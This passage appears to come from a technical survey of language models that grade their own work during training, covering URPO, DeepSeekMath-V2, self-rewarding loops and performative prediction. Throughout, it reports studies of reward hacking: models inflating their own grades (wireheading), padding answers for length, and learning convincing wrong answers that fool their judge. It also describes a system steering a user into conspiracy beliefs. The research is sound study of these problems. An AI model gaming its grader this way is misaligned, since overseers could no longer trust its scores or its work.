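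By then, training had no new outside evidence, and the verifier depended on what it had learned from earlier expert marks. Repeated analysis helps with errors that the verifier catches only sometimes. If it catches a flaw one time in ten, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of 32 analyses will report it. But if the verifier never catches an error, a proof containing it gets a mark of 1 however many analyses it runs, and the next verifier learns to treat the proof as correct.

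Mathematicians provided an outside check on the final results by marking the model's best proofs for three competitions. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human scored 90. For each hard problem, it started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds. These results show that the verifier was good enough to guide training and search on competition problems. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because the team used its own verifier to mark the proofs.

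### A judge corrected on one kind of task and used on another

In Cooper and DeepSeekMath-V2, the judge learns from the same kind of work it scores. Developers also want a judge for open-ended requests, where there is no answer key and expert grading would be expensive.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, merge the judge and the policy into one model, which they call the "referee" and the "player". Both roles learn through the same GRPO updates, but from different data:

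- **Reasoning problems** train the player. An answer key or a program's test cases decide the reward.
- **Human and AI preference data** train the referee. The model scores several existing answers to a prompt, and its reward depends on how closely the scores match the recorded ranking.
- **Open-ended prompts** train the player on the referee's opinion. The model writes eight answers, reads them together, scores each one, and those scores become the rewards.

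The referee's reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. If the recorded order of four answers is A, B, C, D and the referee scores them 9, 6, 7 and 3, it gets five of the six pairs right and one wrong, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The reward is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one.

Training starts with 100 steps on reasoning and preference data alone, so that the model learns to judge before its judgements affect training. After that, each batch mixes all three kinds of data, and the recorded rankings continue to correct the model's judging as it changes.

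Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO beat a policy trained with a separate frozen reward model that had learned from the same preference data. It scored 44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval, and 16.46% against 12.08% on AIME competition problems. Starting from Qwen3-8B, URPO beat the separate reward model setup on AlpacaEval but only matched it on maths. With the standard Llama 3.1 8B, URPO training collapsed, so the researchers switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

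The open-ended prompts helped the player. A run without them scored 31.43 on AlpacaEval, below the untrained model's 41.61. But that same run produced the referee in the paper's headline comparison, which scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of judging, against 83.55 for the separate reward model. The best player came from a different run, with equal amounts of all three kinds of data. The RewardBench comparison doesn't include that run, so URPO doesn't show how well the best player judges.

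URPO's anchor is also less responsive than Cooper's to changes in the policy. Cooper takes its positive examples from the policy's latest answers, while URPO's rankings cover answers that other models wrote before training began. If the policy's style moves away from theirs, accurate rankings of the old answers become weaker evidence that the judge scores new ones well.

Moonshot AI used a related design in 2025 for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. In its announcement, Moonshot wrote that "the model acts as its own critic" on tasks such as writing a research report. The critic compares answers in pairs against written rubrics. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data, then kept updating it during reinforcement learning, using the model's attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot hoped that what the critic learned on those tasks would improve its judgement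 on tasks without such answers.

Two of the rubrics' rules target reward hacking. An answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. Moonshot acknowledges that the critic may favour confident answers to uncertain questions, because the rubrics penalise disclaimers and reward a single clear recommendation. Updates from maths and coding are unlikely to correct this, because an answer key shows only whether an answer is right, not whether it should have been more cautious.

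Kimi K2 did well on open-ended tasks. In July 2025 it was the highest-ranked open model on a public leaderboard based on human votes, and fifth overall. But that result reflects the whole training process, so it doesn't show what updating the critic contributed. To find out, an experimenter could update one copy of the critic on checkable tasks, leave another unchanged, and compare how often each agrees with people about open-ended answers.

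### Does accuracy on checkable tasks carry over?

URPO's experiments come closest to such a comparison. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B after training on different data. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
| Reasoning problems and open-ended prompts | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
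| Preferences only | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 | 83.55 |
| Preferences and open-ended prompts | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
| Preferences and reasoning problems | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 | 85.15 |

Without preference data, the model became somewhat better at judging reasoning and ordinary chat, but barely improved on hard chat and got worse on safety. Some of the improvement may have come from the open-ended prompts in that run. Lu and colleagues conclude that preference data is essential, at least for a model that starts without instruction training, and the results support this.

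They also argue that reasoning skill transfers to judging, because adding reasoning problems to the preference data raised the average from 83.55 to 85.15. The evidence for this is weaker. All the net gain came from hard chat, and accuracy at judging reasoning fell by two points. Adding open-ended prompts instead of reasoning problems produced most of the gain. The improvement may therefore have had little to do with reasoning.

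Even in mathematics, learning to get the right answer doesn't reliably teach a model to judge work. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical errors. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trained a model to alternate between solving a problem and criticising its own steps. When the rewards covered only the final answer and the format, the model's critiques caught 31.6% of faulty steps. Adding a reward for the critiques raised this to 57.3%. The gap is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because GPT-5-mini decided which steps were faulty. On a sample, it agreed with known answers about 90% of the time.

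These results suggest that outside evidence mostly improves the kind of judgement it tests. A judge learns to recognise correct answers from an answer key and to find gaps in proofs from marked proofs. Neither source gives it direct evidence about whether advice is tactful or a summary is fair.

A self-critic may be unable to detect some failures. *RLVP* (2026) tested whether a model acting as an agent could detect its own rule violations. The self-critic caught violations that were obvious in the text but almost never caught those that required tracking earlier actions, such as overwriting a file without first reading it. Giving it the rules didn't help, and larger critics had the same problem. A program could check for that violation using a log of the agent's actions. No simple rule captures violations of the user's intent. The self-critic was useful for finding these after the fact, but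 it collapsed when used as a training reward.

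## What the training objective is when the grader changes

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two things that people often conflate when they discuss what a model is trained to do. The *reward process* is everything that observes the model's behaviour, scores it and turns the score into a weight update. The *specified goal* is whatever that process rewards. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, the specified goal is collecting gold coins, and the program that counts them is part of the reward process. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely to mean any signal used to calculate training updates, so the preference pairs in DPO count too.

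We can find the specified goal by holding the reward process fixed, changing the circumstances, and checking what the process still rewards. If we put the coin-collecting model somewhere with few coins and many gold cupcakes, the same process would still reward collecting coins but not cupcakes, so the specified goal was coins rather than gold things in general.

Carlsmith doubts that this test picks out a single, privileged goal. The answer depends on what counts as the reward process, and he admits that the line between that process and the thing it rewards quickly blurs. This matters little for coins, but it is the main difficulty for a model that grades itself. Suppose M₁ has scored four answers about a wine stain, and a developer asks what M₁'s successor would have earned for a different answer. If the developer holds M₁'s weights fixed, the answer is a definite number. If the developer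 instead holds fixed the rule that the model grades itself, a model that answers differently has different weights, so it may also grade differently.

### The judge of the moment

The narrowest way to define the objective is to hold fixed the judge that scored the current round's answers. Each round of Yuan and colleagues' loop trains against a frozen judge, and anyone who saved M₁'s weights can check how M₁ would have scored an answer the policy never wrote. Within a round, the objective is therefore as clear as it was for InstructGPT.

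But this objective lasts only one round. M₂ trains on M₁'s scores and M₃ on M₂'s, so M₃'s own scores play no part in training M₃. The change of judge matters because successive judges can disagree. In the CREAM experiments on smaller models, the first two judges' rankings of the same answers agreed slightly less than chance would predict. With majority voting, a "round" is a single weight update, so on this reading the objective would change hundreds of times in a run.

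The objective could also be defined more broadly as "write what the current judge scores highly". This rule stays the same in every round and covers voting and confidence rewards as well as written verdicts. However, it can't rank two answers without a specified judge, and a model that came to score rambling answers highly, and to write them, would fully satisfy it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem with a person as the judge. In its main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. At first Bob hates this and would score it −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he scores it +100 each time. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps. Whether this serves Bob well depends on whether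 it is judged by his original preferences or his later ones.

Several of their objectives match options for a self-graded model.

| Objective | Whose verdict counts for Bob | Counterpart in self-graded training |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob as he is at each moment | Whatever the current judge approves |
| Myopic | Bob now, ignoring what comes later | This round's judge |
| Initial | Bob before the system changed him | The first judge, frozen |
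| Final | Bob at the end, looking back | The last judge, scoring everything |
| Privileged | A version someone has decided is right | The developers' intention |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in every one. Some reward the system for steering the person, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Sticking with the initial Bob avoids one problem but locks in anything he was wrong about. Yuan and colleagues object to frozen judges for the same reason.

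Bob's case is hard partly because his later self has some claim to be heard, even if the system produced that self. M₃'s opinions have no such claim, so a developer who thinks M₃ has gone wrong can overrule it, but doing so requires a standard that doesn't come from M₃.

### Things that stay put: the rubric, the seed data and the intention

The rubric's text is an attractive candidate for the training objective because the developers chose it, anyone can read it, and it stays the same in every round. It also shapes some of what the judge rewards, as the neglect of correctness in Yuan and colleagues' rubric suggests.

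A rubric can't score anything without a judge to apply it, and in self-graded training the judge keeps changing. Wu and colleagues' judge ended up awarding 4.75 and 4.9 on a scale of whole points, although the rubric hadn't changed. If the rubric alone defined the objective, the objective would have stayed the same while the scores used for training changed. Voting and confidence rewards have no rubric.

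The seed data are better described as the starting point of training than as its target. They are the only outside evidence about quality in Yuan and colleagues' loop, and most of the judge's accuracy came from them, but they are used only before the loop starts. If M₃ drifts away from the rankings in the Open Assistant data, nothing in the procedure corrects it. The starting point can still determine where training ends, as an example below shows.

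An anchor describes the objective better when it keeps correcting the grader throughout training. Cooper's answer key does this for its reward model, so "give the answer in the key" is a reasonable description of Cooper's specified goal. In URPO and Kimi K2, the same holds only for tasks that have keys or recorded rankings. On open-ended requests, the anchor affects the reward through what the judge has learned on other tasks.

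The last candidate is what the developers meant, such as "be helpful" or "solve the problem". This can be the specified goal. Carlsmith counts being helpful, harmless and honest as the specified goal in an imagined, near-perfect version of training on human feedback, which rewards a model exactly to the degree that it has those qualities. Without that perfection, the developers' intention is a standard for judging the goal and can't be the goal itself, because reward hacking earns real reward.

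*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* replicated self-rewarding with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Three rounds of the ordinary loop raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 16.1% to 28.4%. Its average answer also grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters, and its length-controlled win rate barely moved, from 23.5% to 24.0%. The developers wanted better answers, but much of what the loop rewarded was length.

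### Fixed or changeable, concrete or platonic

Carlsmith draws two further distinctions between reward processes. He is interested in a different question, what a trained model might come to care about, but we can also use his distinctions to sort the candidates.

A model trained in 2023 might learn to behave in ways that would score well under the process its developers used that year, and keep doing so in 2024. Carlsmith calls that target a *fixed* reward process. The model might instead learn to score well under whatever process its developers are using at the time, which is a *changeable* one. A fixed target gives the model less reason to interfere with the grading, because nothing it does can alter the 2023 standards. Carlsmith still thinks changeable targets are more likely, because a model that kept serving the 2023 standards would lose reward wherever the 2024 process differed, and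 training would correct it.

This argument is weaker for self-rewarding training, where rounds take the place of years. The correction depends on the new judge giving low scores to what the old judge scored highly. If the policy and the judge share the same weights, an old standard that persists in the policy's writing may well persist in its judging too, and then no later judge penalises it. The argument works much better for Cooper, where the reward model is separate and its corrections come from an answer key.

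Carlsmith's other distinction, which he calls even hazier, is between the output of a physical process that actually runs (*concrete*) and the output of an abstract one, such as what a hypothetical panel would think (*platonic*). The current judge's score is concrete. The score a careful reader would award under the rubric is platonic, because no such reader takes part in the training. M₁'s score falls in between after its round, because a developer who kept the weights could run M₁ again, although it no longer scores anything.

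The distinction matters because a model could interfere with a concrete process. Carlsmith finds it much less clear what a model aiming at a hypothetical verdict would do. The only candidates for the objective that stay fixed are the rubric as properly read and the developers' intention, and both are platonic. The ones that produce the numbers used in training are concrete and can change.

### Following the judge or moving it

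The objective "whatever the current judge approves" has two readings, which can push training in opposite directions. Here θ denotes the model's weights, π_θ the policy, and R_θ(y) the score the same weights give answer y when acting as the judge.

On the first reading, each round treats the judge as a constant:

θ_(t+1) maximises E[ R_θt(y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_θt ), with y drawn from π_θ

Only the policy varies in that line. The judge keeps the weights θ_t it had when the round began. On the second reading, a single score depends on θ twice over, and training should make it as large as possible:

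J(θ) = E[ R_θ(y) ], with y drawn from π_θ

The gradient of this joint score has two parts:

∇J(θ) = E[ R_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇R_θ(y) ]

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient. The second part changes the weights so that the judge gives the same answers higher scores. Yuan and colleagues' loop, meta-rewarding, majority voting and Cooper all leave out the second part because they treat the score as a constant when computing the update.

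For example, suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. The judge scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the probability that the policy writes B, so B's score rises as B becomes more common.

If p starts at 0.3, the judge gives B a score of 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, which is less than A's 0.5, so the round makes B rarer. That lowers B's score, and the next round makes it rarer still. If p starts at 0.5, B scores 0.55, so it becomes more common and its score rises. The dividing line is p = 0.4, where the two answers tie. The table shows the exact values for each round with β = 0.1.

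| Probability of B | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting below the line | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Starting above the line | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Now maximise the joint score instead. It is the average over both answers:

J(p) = 0.5 · (1 − p) + p · (0.3 + 0.5p) = 0.5 − 0.2p + 0.5p²

J is 0.5 at p = 0 and 0.8 at p = 1, so the best policy always writes B. The slope is p − 0.2, which is +0.10 at p = 0.3. It breaks down into −0.05 from the ordinary gradient, because B currently scores less than A, and +0.15 from the extra part, because writing B more often raises B's score. So from p = 0.3, training on the joint score drives p to 1, while round-by-round training drives it to 0. From p = 0.5 both go to 1. (Small steps on the joint score also get stuck if they start low enough. Below p = 0.2 the slope is negative and they slide to p = 0, although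 p = 1 scores higher.)

The scores don't show which result is better, because the example doesn't specify what the answers are worth. If B is flattery with a true value of 0.3, the round-by-round run from p = 0.3 ends at the better answer, and the joint maximiser gets its 0.8 by making the judge score flattery more highly. If B is the better answer and the judge scores it too low while it is rare, the joint maximiser does better. Leaving out the extra gradient doesn't make a run safe either, since the run that starts at p = 0.5 ends at B with or without it.

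In this example, a seed set that puts the first model at 0.3 and one that puts it at 0.5 lead to opposite results under the same rule, even though neither set is used once the loop is running.

### Stable points and optimal points

The two readings have standard names in work on *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky, charges a high interest rate, and thereby makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that its own use produces.

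They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the forecaster predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the forecast shifts it a little. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives θ = 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X = +1, the forecast is then 75%, and the coin comes up heads 75% of the time.

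The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33. At that value, the forecast is 83% but the true probability is 77%. The exaggerated forecast has a lower average squared error than the accurate one, 0.183 against 0.188, because exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The same thing happened with the joint maximiser and answer B, where the higher score came partly from changing what the score measured.

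In the A and B example, p = 0 and p = 1 are both stable, but only p = 1 is optimal. (The tie at p = 0.4 is also technically stable, but the smallest change moves training away from it.) An optimal point can also be unstable. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) gives a case with two actions, *a* and *b*, whose rewards are ½ − εθ and ½ + εθ when the policy chooses *a* with probability θ. Always choosing *b* is stable and earns ½ per step. Choosing *a* with probability ¼ earns ½ + ε/8 on average, the most any policy can get. But *b* then has a higher reward than *a*, so a learner that retrains against the current rewards will stop choosing *a* and go back to earning ½.

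Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one sharp minimum) and the data shift only gently as the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal points also lie close together. Mandal and colleagues prove a comparable result for reinforcement learning, where the penalty on the policy must be strong relative to how sharply the rewards respond to the policy.

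The A and B example works the same way if the penalty always uses the same reference model. With β = 0.25, every starting point leads to p ≈ 0.24 if the reference model is at p = 0.3, and to p ≈ 0.60 if it is at p = 0.5. The loop no longer moves to an extreme, and where it settles depends on the reference model.

In the setting that Fu and colleagues analyse, however, the reference is the current model, so it changes every round. A penalty with a moving reference slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it goes. The runs in the table above used a moving reference and headed to 0.02 and 0.98.

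*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable solutions can be far from optimal. They and later researchers treat the optimal point as the goal. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier work for settling for stable policies. Their algorithm estimates the whole gradient, including the part that retraining ignores, by trying slightly different policies and measuring the reward each one gets in the environment it creates. They prove that the algorithm reaches the optimum if the penalty outweighs the environment's response.

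That preference makes sense for a bank, which loses real money on bad loans whatever the cause. It doesn't carry over to a model rewarded by its own scores, because the optimal point is then the policy and judge that together produce the highest scores, and a developer has no particular reason to want that combination.

When a judge learns from human comparisons, the best-fitting reward model depends on which policy wrote the compared answers, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. A model that compares two answers directly avoids this dependence in the ideal case, but may not with limited data. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual pipeline may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited data, because the reward model was fitted to answers from a policy that training has since changed.

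*SAIL* (2024) responds with a nested problem, in which the policy trains on the reward model and the reward model has to fit people's preferences among the answers that this policy writes. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) still describes the shift as largely unaddressed in practice, and says the nested problem takes a lot of computation to solve. Accounting for the policy's influence helps here because people's preferences stay outside the loop, so a reward model can be wrong about them. Yuan and colleagues' loop has no such outside standard after it has used the seed data.

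### Which description fits which scheme

| Scheme | When the judge changes | Best description of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Never during the run | The reward model's score |
| Self-rewarding | Between rounds | A series of goals, each set by the previous model |
| Meta-rewarding | Between rounds | The same, plus a separate goal for judgements in two rounds |
| Majority voting, likelihood rewards | Every update | Certainty about the model's own answer |
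| Cooper | Every update | The answer key, as far as the corrections reach |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Between iterations | Experts' marks, then the verifier's extension of them |
| URPO | Every update | Keys and rankings on some tasks, the model's own scores on the rest |

Meta-rewarding lacks the extra term in the joint gradient that moves the judge towards higher scores, but training on the meta-judge's preference for generous judgements had a similar effect.

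The label-free rewards turn out to be the simplest case, even though their grader changes most often. Write p_a for the probability of answer a, and compare the two parts of the gradient for each reward:

- If an answer's reward is its share of the solutions, p_a, the joint score is Σ p_a². The ordinary part of the gradient is Σ p_a ∇p_a, and the extra part is exactly the same again. Leaving it out halves the step and doesn't change the direction.
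- If the reward is log p_a, the joint score is Σ p_a log p_a. The extra part is Σ p_a ∇ log p_a = Σ ∇p_a, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one.
- If the reward is 1 for the majority answer and the sample is large, a tiny change in the policy doesn't change the winner, so the extra part is zero except at an exact tie. The joint score is the probability of the most common answer.

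In all three cases, ordinary training increases a fixed function of the policy, and training the policy to follow the judge is equivalent to training it to move the judge. Each function measures how certain the policy is, so any policy that always gives the same answer to a given question is stable and optimal, whether or not that answer is right. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this for likelihood rewards, describing the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

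For a judge that reads answers and applies a rubric, there may be no such function. Suppose the judge prefers B when the policy mostly writes A, C when it mostly writes B, and A when it mostly writes C. Round-by-round training would cycle through the three answers forever, and no score would rise throughout. This is a problem for the remaining candidate, which defines the objective as the loop's end state. A self-graded model is perhaps more likely to raise its scores for the answers it already writes often than to lower them, so cycles may be rare. But the example with only A and B has two possible end states, and only the starting point determines which one the loop reaches.

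The advantage of treating the end state as the objective is that it gives a single target for the whole run. For majority voting it is also a good forecast, since the run on DAPO did end with one stock answer. The published self-rewarding runs never reached an end state. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds and Wu and colleagues after four. The loop's own objective also leaves out Claude 2, which helped decide when each of Yuan's rounds stopped.

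### Two graders in one model

All of this assumes that the current model evaluates an answer in only one way. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* tests that assumption and finds it false. Any model trained with DPO contains two graders, the judge that responds to a scoring prompt and the reward implied by the DPO formula. The researchers ran three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B, with 4,000 prompts a round, and counted how often the two graders preferred different answers from the same pair.

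| Pairs on which the two graders disagreed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs the model had just trained on | 50.0% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| New pairs for the next round | 49.5% | 50.3% | 52.5% |

Two random labelers would disagree half the time. The first row is more surprising, because the implied reward was trained on labels from the previous model's judge and should have learned them. The disagreement in that row is therefore mostly between one round's judge and the next.

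Mistral-7B was only about 50% accurate on RewardBench with the judging prompt, which is no better than guessing. A grader that guesses will disagree with the other about half the time, however good the other is. The disagreement therefore shows that Mistral-7B's written verdicts provided very little signal for training, not that the model has two coherent sets of standards. Mistral-7B-Instruct judged somewhat better, at about 60%, and both models were more accurate on the pairs where their two graders agreed.

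The researchers penalise disagreement between the graders during training and run DPO only on pairs where they agree. The penalty includes a term that favours confident verdicts, because otherwise the graders could agree perfectly by rating every pair fifty-fifty. After three rounds, Mistral-7B trained this way had a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 10.7% for ordinary self-rewarding and 15.9% for a frozen external reward model.

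That large gain came from changing the specified goal from "what the judge prefers" to "what both graders prefer". The new goal filters out preferences that only one grader has, but not those they share. The researchers had to manually add a length penalty to the graders' scores to counter a shared bias towards longer answers.

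## Whether self-scoring ends in self-approval

A self-graded model's average score can rise because its answers improved, because the judge became more lenient, or because the answers changed in ways that win points without being better. The average score alone can't distinguish these causes. In the last two cases, the model may be heading for *self-approval*, where its scores for its own answers rise or stay high regardless of their quality.

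### Telling the explanations apart

A developer who keeps the old model's weights and a sample of its answers can score old and new answers with both the old and the new judge. The developer then has people rate the same answers, or rates them against an answer key or some other anchor. The numbers below are invented and use a five-point scale.

| Scored by | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
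| Old judge | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| New judge | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| People, if the answers improved | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| People, if the answers exploit the judge | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The training log would show a rise from 3.6 to 4.5. The old judge gives the new answers 3.9, so 0.3 points of the rise come from the policy. The other 0.6 points are judge drift, because the new judge gives those same answers 4.5.

The new judge scores the old answers 0.5 points higher than the old judge does, and the new answers 0.6 points higher. The extra 0.1 matters more for training than the 0.5 that both sets of answers receive.

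The old judge's extra 0.3 could come from better answers or from answers that exploit its mistakes, and we can tell which only by checking the anchor, people's ratings. The answers improved if people also rate them 0.3 higher, but not if people's ratings stay at 3.5. In real runs, the increase can easily come from both.

Published experiments tend to fill in only part of such a table. The drift test in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, fills in only the left-hand column.

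### Why leniency alone earns nothing

If a judge gives every answer an extra point, the update doesn't change. DPO uses only the order of the answers, and in policy-gradient methods a baseline cancels any bonus they share. GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, so even doubling every gap between them would change nothing. Training therefore doesn't reinforce a judge's leniency, at least when it covers only the answers and not the judgments.

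Leniency does cause trouble at the top of the scale. If four answers deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, a judge that is one point too generous gives them 3, 4, 5 and 5, so the best two tie. At two points too generous the scores are 4, 5, 5 and 5, and at three points all four get 5. Yuan and colleagues' loop would then drop the prompt. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a similar result for GRPO with a reward that combines a judge's score with the chance that a plan works when executed. If the judge gives every plan in the group the same score, only the execution part ranks them.

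When scores are just below the ceiling, GRPO has the opposite problem. If three answers score 5 and the fourth scores 4.9, the normalised rewards are +0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the fourth had scored 1. A random difference of a tenth of a point then has as much influence as a real failure.

Uneven leniency is more dangerous than uniform leniency because it changes the ranking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes code reviews in which a judge rewarded conventional names and clean structure and gave too little weight to runtime faults. The judge gave one codebase 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 2. Training against such a judge would favour tidy code over working code, even if the judge's average score never moved.

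### Three ways approval can feed itself

Self-approval can grow only if training rewards the model for judging its own work more generously, or changes how it judges as a side effect.

The most direct way is to reward the grading itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. (*Wireheading* means interfering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) They compared three conditions:

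- The model answers, grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward.
- The model answers and grades itself, but the reward comes from an external measure and ignores the grade.
- The model only answers, and the external measure sets the reward.

The tasks were classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence news summaries. The summaries were scored with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. On summaries, Llama's reward in the first condition rose to about 0.95 while its ROUGE score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the ROUGE score was about 0.20.

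The constant-bonus argument doesn't apply here, because the grade is part of the text the model is learning to write. Suppose the model writes the same summary twice, grades it 0.6 the first time and 0.9 the second, and the baseline is 0.75. The update makes the model less likely to write "0.6" and more likely to write "0.9". In Yuan and colleagues' loop, a lucky high grade would make only the summary more likely, because the training pairs never include judgements.

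Some of the inflation occurred without the incentive. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average external score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect. Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20 even with the incentive. Mistral got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and inflate its grades at the same time. The experiment is small, with two models and 500 training steps each, but it isolates the effect of the incentive well because the first two conditions differ only in whether the grade sets the reward.

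Meta-rewarding also trains on judgements. Its meta-judge came to pick the judgement with the higher score almost every time, so the judgement pairs mostly taught the model to score generously. URPO and DeepSeekMath-V2 also reward judgements, but for matching recorded rankings or the verifier's marks, so an overgenerous judgement loses reward. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) first trains a model's answers and self-evaluations together, then corrects the self-evaluations by training only their text on an external judge's actual scores.

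The second way is through shared weights. Learning to write in a certain style may change how the same weights score that style. No experiment described so far isolates this effect in a self-rewarding loop, but there is a good deal of evidence, covered below, that judges tend to favour text from their own model.

The third is to calculate the reward from the policy's own outputs, as majority voting and confidence rewards do. When an answer becomes more common, its reward rises immediately, without any change in a separate judge. The runs that collapsed into one stock answer used this kind of reward.

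| Scheme | How approval could grow | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | Shared weights | Ties produce no training pairs |
| Meta-rewarding | Rewarded judgements and shared weights | Judgement pairs in only two rounds |
| Voting and confidence rewards | Reward calculated from the policy's outputs | Early stopping, stored votes or easier problems |
| URPO | Rewarded judgements and shared weights | Recorded rankings |
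| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Rewarded self-marks and shared weights | The verifier's marks |
| Cooper | None, since the reward model is separate | The answer key |
| Frozen judge | None | The judge can't change |

The last two rows rule out a judge that becomes biased toward its own policy, but the policy could still find the judge's mistakes.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

The simplest test counts how often a judge picks its own model's answer, but this can mislead. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that when a strong model judges its own answers against a much weaker model's, it may be right to prefer its own every time. A fair test needs an independent assessment of answer quality.

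Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks where a program can check the judge's verdict. These included IFEval, where answers must follow instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where code must pass tests. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed requirements that an answer had failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly passes 6% of the failed requirements in its own answers and 4% of those in unrelated models' answers would have a ratio of 1.5.

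Most of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1 on code. The highest was GPT-5's, at about 20, but its verdicts on code were 97% correct overall, so its ratio compares two small numbers. On IFEval, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations where the reference was a majority vote of five models, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71, so it judged its own answers more harshly than others'. Scoring answers against separate requirements produced much less bias than asking which of two answers was better.

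Other recent studies mostly find this bias too. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked all eight models' answers to medical questions. Every model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which covers several languages, found that in most pairs of judge and related model, the judge favored the related model more than human raters and control judges did.

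These figures don't transfer directly to an ordinary self-rewarding loop, where a model scores only its own answers. A general bias toward its own writing raises every score by about the same amount and cancels out when the answers are compared. The bias would matter more in a loop that mixes sources. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* has the current model score its own answers alongside answers from its initial version, so a bias toward its current style could rank the older answers last regardless of quality. Even in an ordinary loop, a model might favor its most typical answers, which would resemble the sharpening that likelihood rewards produce. The studies of self-preference don't test this because they compare answers from different models.

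### Wrong answers that look right

The clearest evidence that a self-graded model can learn to satisfy its judge without improving comes from a single-author preprint, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A program checked the final answers against the answer key, but neither the judge nor the training used the results.

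Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's thinking mode and asking for a short structured reply. After two iterations with the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate on the 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. On a subset of 128 problems, Zhou also showed the frozen original judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Because the judge was the same both times, this increase came from changes in the answers, not from a more lenient judge.

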